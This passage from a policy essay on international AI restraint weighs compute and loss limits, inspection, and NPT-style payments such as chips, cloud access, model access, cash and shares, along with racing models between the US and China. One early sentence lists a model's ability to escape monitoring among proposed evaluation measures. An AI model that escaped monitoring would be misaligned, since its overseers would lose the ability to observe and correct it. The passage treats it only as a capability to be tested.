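Pachocki's alternative, a limit on loss, would capture improvements in the first stage of training even when the amount of computing stayed the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answers that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on the first stage could push developers to do more reinforcement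 learning, which has its own safety risks.

Anthropic would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the company's research is already done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. These measures are closer to what people fear about AI than a count of operations, but evaluators would have to see much more. A rival government that would let inspectors count its chips might refuse to let them test its best model.

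Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms directly, because they think a limit on computing would not do enough. Barnett (2025) supports this view in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He studied 36 algorithmic improvements used in two leading models and found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such research much. To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview scientists, and governments would encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But it would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and new algorithms are much easier to hide than data centres.

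### When the leader expects a decisive advantage

All of these schemes depend on both countries wanting the limit, or at least the warning. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If the leader expects a permanent and decisive advantage, it gains by surprising its rival, and a warning would reduce that advantage, though the country that is behind would welcome one.

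Phasing does not solve this problem. Schelling's small contributions work because neither side can gain much by cheating on any one of them. If a single secret training run could decide the competition, the parties could not divide the gain from it into portions small enough to be safe. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, the forbidden weapon would be so valuable that even excellent monitoring might not deter a violation.

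The length of the steps matters too. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The first step of the illustrative schedule lasts twice as long. If the leading country expected a breakthrough within months, it could sign the declarations and have the new model before anyone counted its chips. The other country would suspect this and demand checks on training runs first, but the leading country would most want to postpone those checks.

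Equal access would also affect the two countries differently. Inspectors visiting the leading country's laboratories might learn how their own country could catch up, while the leading country's inspectors would mainly confirm that the other was behind. A METR employee argues in *total research transparency would be nice* that full openness about research would erase much of the United States' lead over China. He therefore expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. Checks that reveal only whether a claim is true would reduce this loss, though they could not resolve a leading country's objections to the limit itself.

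A six-month lead may also be too short to count on, and a country can lose control of its own AI even if it is ahead. The July request is some evidence that people on the leading side see this. Most of the signatories work for leading American AI companies, and they asked their government to help create a way to slow down. But they do not speak for that government, whose president opposes strong regulation.

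Scher and colleagues suggest rewards for other countries that hesitate, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These would probably appeal much more to a state without its own advanced AI than to the leading state.

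## Proposals to pay for AI restraint with chips, model access or shared income

The rewards that Scher and colleagues suggest for hesitant countries have a nuclear precedent. Under the NPT of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, other members promised to help them with civilian nuclear power. Several researchers want a similar exchange for AI, in which countries would accept limits or inspections and receive chips, access to advanced models or a share of the income. Such transfers are usually called benefit sharing, though many supporters of benefit sharing want it to help poorer countries and would ask for nothing in return.

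### What civilian nuclear help bought

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the two powers then revised the draft. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and Article III requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic development.

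In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit alliances for part of this restraint, but think civilian nuclear help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to renounce weapons. They also report Swango's dissenting argument from 2014 that Washington had not committed to helping the states that renounced weapons, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning support for the treaty. Both claims could be true, since a promise of help can persuade states to sign even if some of the help later goes to states that didn't.

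Civilian help also aided weapons programmes. In 1974 India, which never joined the NPT, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, which belonged to the treaty, began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in 1990 to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in French and Soviet reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good.

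American law tries to reduce this danger. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, every country that receives American nuclear exports under a cooperation agreement must accept IAEA safeguards and promise not to enrich, reprocess or pass on the material without American consent. The State Department also encourages partners to buy fuel on the market instead of learning to enrich uranium. A country that buys its fuel can run a power station, but it has to keep buying fuel and cannot easily make a bomb.

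Under the NPT, the two superpowers kept their own weapons and offered help to other countries, and neither compensated the other for stopping. The treaty is therefore a better model for a joint offer by the United States and China to the rest of the world than for a deal in which one compensates the other. Help was also available to every member that renounced nuclear weapons, so a country did not need to start a weapons programme to qualify, whereas North Korea was offered reactors after it broke an inspection agreement.

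These cases suggest that any concession should meet three conditions: the provider can withdraw it after a violation, it does not make the recipient better able to cheat, and the recipient can trust the provider to continue it. Iraq's fuel failed the first two, and North Korea's unfinished reactors failed the third.

### Chips for countries that follow the rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes the closest AI counterpart to the NPT. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous AI from non-members. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for the shared benefits, which would go mainly to members in the Global South. These members could choose between cheaper access to models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, training and cash.

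In return, each member would apply common safety standards and monitor its large computing providers. Experts from an international body would carry out inspections or evaluations, and members would assess each other. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe thought this threat would work because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

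He left open whether China could join, but warned that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement if China stayed out. The threat of expulsion would also have little effect on China, which already faces American export controls. The equivalent incentive for China would be relief from those controls. Washington has so far granted some relief in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

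O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips. Better algorithms increase this risk, because a shipment that looks too small to be dangerous at signing might be large enough a year later. Selling the machines that make chips would be riskier still because, like a country given an enrichment plant instead of reactor fuel, the recipient would eventually need no more shipments.

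The supplier can end cloud access at once. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that a provider can also adjust the computing power it offers as needs change. It could classify what customers are running to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. A country that offers cloud access in return for restraint therefore gains some ability to verify compliance, since its own companies operate the machines.

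A rival would probably dislike cloud access for the same reason. The provider could learn when the rival's researchers were busy and how much computing they used, the kind of exposure that worries Daley. The rival would also come to depend on a service that another government could stop. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the provider suddenly withdraws them.

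Engineers might find an option between the two. Future chips could contain mechanisms that block certain uses after export, though O'Keefe calls this speculative. Exporters could also supply chips in the small, poorly connected groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest for monitored data centres, but the recipient might rewire them.

Governments already use chips as leverage. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. By May, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends helping to build secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommends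 offering other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for advanced computing of their own, but none of these offers was for China.

### Access to advanced models

A developer can let foreigners use a model over the internet or give them its weights. Internet access lets the developer limit what users do, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer that hands over the weights cannot get them back, and the recipient can remove the model's safeguards.

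Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on low- and middle-income countries. Companies or governments in the leading AI countries would fund access to AI through subsidies or lower prices. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. They suggest making access conditional on joining international safety agreements, but they do not specify how much inspection a country should accept in return for a given amount of access.

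Governments have offered only small sums so far. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. At the price assumed in the last section, that would buy about 3,200 H100s, a tenth of what one training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Recipients may also be able to choose between competing offers. China promises shared benefits too, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, and O'Keefe expects his scheme to compete with Chinese offers that come with fewer conditions. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the rivalry between the two countries significantly influences who receives the benefits. If they are competing for partners, neither country can ask for much inspection in return.

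China might value access to American models because it officially has little. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China from their main services. But China has capable models of its own, so American ones would advance it by months rather than years. Its developers could also catch up by using the American models for research or by training their own models on the answers, which Washington already complains about. Giving China model access in return for restraint could thus reduce the American lead while the agreement was still in force.

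### Safety technology

During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have them because an accidental or rogue launch would have endangered Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses whether the United States should help China with AI in the same way.

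RAND's answer is cautious because much of the technology has two uses. Developers can train a model on human ratings to make it follow American values or the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

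Safer technology can also encourage riskier use. American officials did not share the nuclear locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Likewise, China might deploy a somewhat more reliable AI system in its military while the system was still unreliable enough to start a crisis. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster after being given seatbelts and brakes.

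RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but it thinks a delay of even a few months could matter. It therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so the United States could learn from China as well.

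RAND discusses China directly and hopes that early contact between experts will make later cooperation easier, but it does not propose trading safety technology for inspections. Such technology would give the United States little leverage, because the United States wants Chinese AI to be safe and would lose something by withholding it. Dennis and colleagues give a similar example from space, where the United States shares tracking data with China to prevent satellite collisions.

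Verification equipment is a partial exception, since sharing it could help both countries reach an agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear limits. Both countries benefited from that work, so it was not a payment by one to the other.

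### A share of the income

Cash is the most flexible payment, and it can come from companies or governments. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owned AI shares and distributed the dividends.

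Recipients would have reason to doubt these promises. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. OpenAI initially capped investors' profits and committed the rest to a non-profit, but was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. These schemes are also meant mainly to reduce poverty and compensate people who lose work, so most do not specify any restraint in return.

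*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments everywhere, including rivals, be able to buy shares in the company or companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), probably in the United States. AGI here means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might hold up to 20% of a company. Foreigners would pay for their shares, so the concession is permission to invest and protection for the investment.

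Bostrom's scheme could also reward restraint. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government could offer the most powerful shares in return for cooperation. Bostrom leaves the framework's content to governments, so he does not specify what inspectors would see.

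The main danger to a foreign shareholder is that the host government seizes the company, taxes away its profits or forces foreigners to sell. Bostrom proposes laws, treaties and public pledges to guard against this. He would also put many of the company's data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Putting data centres abroad would reassure investors, but it would also give a rival control of chips it might want to use itself.

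If China were offered shares in American AI companies in return for restraint, it would remember that Iran's money abroad was blocked. Shares are just as easy to freeze, because the company's records and the host country's courts determine who can use them. Wide ownership might protect China's shares, since investors in many countries, including wealthy Americans, would also lose if Washington stopped respecting property rights.

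### Why the payer might stop

The table compares the payments on the three tests.

| Payment | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient cheat? | What would keep the payer paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Only future deliveries and support | Yes, they can train forbidden models | Exporters' income; the recipient keeps what has arrived |
| Relief from chip controls | Only for future sales | Yes, in the same way | Exporters' income, though a president can restore controls |
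| Cloud computing | Yes, at once | Less, if the provider checks its use | Providers' income |
| Internet access to models | Yes, at once | Somewhat, by speeding up research | Developers' income |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Nothing needed after delivery |
| Safety technology | No | Sometimes | The payer's own wish for safer AI abroad |
| Cash | Only future instalments | Indirectly, since it can buy equipment | Fear that the recipient will resume its programme |
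| Shares | By freezing or seizing them | Little, unless owners get technical information | Property law and other investors |

Cloud computing and internet access to models do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. If the side granting access can cut it off and the recipient has no alternative, the recipient cannot punish a broken promise. O'Keefe wants benefit sharing to empower the recipient without helping it defect, but the recipient's ability to defect may be what makes the other side keep its promises.

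Stafford and Trager show this in a model of two countries racing to develop transformative AI. In each period, a country can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that harms both countries, or transformative AI itself. The first country to develop transformative AI gains and the other loses. The leading country can offer its rival something in return for stopping research.

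Suppose the leader pays its rival in money to stop racing. The leader's advantage then grows until the leader no longer fears the rival and stops paying. The rival can predict this, so it would start racing again shortly before that point. The leader can predict that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the two may never reach an agreement.

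The leading country can keep the gap between itself and its rival constant by sharing an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The rival then stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. This favours offering knowledge over money or cloud access, which lets a country use a technology without learning how it works.

In one numerical example with high stakes, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the country behind would rather race, and if it is three, the leader would rather not share. If the harm from losing is only a quarter as large, the deal fails whatever the size of the lead, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give anything away. With other values in the model, money works and sharing does not. Nobody knows how to measure the gap between the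 United States and China in discoveries, so the model can't be used to tell which case applies to them.

Sharing can sometimes work even if the leader cannot check whether its rival is doing secret research. This happens when the transformative technology is far off, or when accidents are likely or would have serious consequences, because secret research is then not worth the risk. The model assumes, however, that an accident would reveal the research and that the rival could not use its hidden discoveries unnoticed, and neither assumption is certain to hold for software.

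The two American aims are therefore hard to combine. A government that wants to keep its lead will prefer to offer compensation that it can withdraw and from which the recipient learns nothing, while a rival that fears being abandoned will want something it can keep, preferably something that helps it return to the race.

### Whether a near-equal rival has a price

Most benefit-sharing proposals are for countries that could not build advanced AI soon anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, presents shared technology as an incentive for states behind the frontier. Such countries give up little by accepting limits, and many want to be on good terms with the suppliers. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

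China would have to give up much more. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own programme even if it owned a lot of American AI shares and trusted Washington to respect them. The United States could still refuse to sell it the best AI for security reasons, and a dividend would not protect it from a stronger American military. He concludes that the right to invest is not enough to make rivals stop but might make them hurry less. Dennis and colleagues only briefly discuss payments to competitors. They imagine an extremely dominant United States reassuring others that their basic interests are safe, and they expect any such programme to face greater political and security problems.

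Suppose, as an invented example, that winning the race is worth 100, each country must spend 10 to take part, and the rival has a 40% chance of winning. The rival can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from racing, and the leader can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If the rival drops out in return for a share of the 100, the leader still spends 10 but is certain to win. It can then give away up to 40 and be no worse off than if both had raced, so any share between 30% and 40% suits both, provided the rival trusts the leader to pay. Bostrom's 20% would give the rival less than it expects from racing.

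Now suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay after winning. A promised share of 40% is then worth 20 to the rival, less than the 30 it expects from racing, so it will race. Matching that 30 would take a promise of 60%, which the leader would not make. The rival would accept 40% if it trusted the leader to pay. This example leaves out the danger of being at the winner's mercy, which would lead the rival to demand an even larger share.

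The result changes if racing endangers both countries. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing to win, but one country working carefully alone can avoid it. The rival can then expect only 10 from racing. A 20% share becomes attractive, and is still worth 10, as much as racing, if the rival thinks the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept. Bostrom similarly argues that even a great power might slow down and rely on the shared project if racing clearly carried an extreme risk to everyone's survival. But a country convinced of that risk might stop for its own sake, with the share only making that decision easier.

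A rival may also want things it cannot build for itself, such as foreign customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which countries would restrict trade in AI products with any country that lacked a certificate of compliance. China could lose foreign customers by staying out, however good its own models were. The threat would be strongest if most large economies took part, and much weaker if China could form its own trading group.

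Security assurances more directly address the fear of being at the winner's mercy. Bostrom mentions arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts as possible additions to his scheme. The record of such promises is discouraging. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014. An assurance would be more believable if China kept the means to defend itself, including some military AI, but the United States would then get less restraint in return.

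Joint ownership from the start would avoid some of this. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls for the United States and China to back a single leading laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and be designed to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

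If two countries ran a joint laboratory, neither would have to wait for the other to win and then send it chips or dividends. Each would presumably have staff inside who could see much of the laboratory's work. But both would have to close or limit their other projects, and each would still need to check that the other had no secret one. The leading country would also share its most valuable knowledge with its main rival before it had much evidence that the rival would comply.
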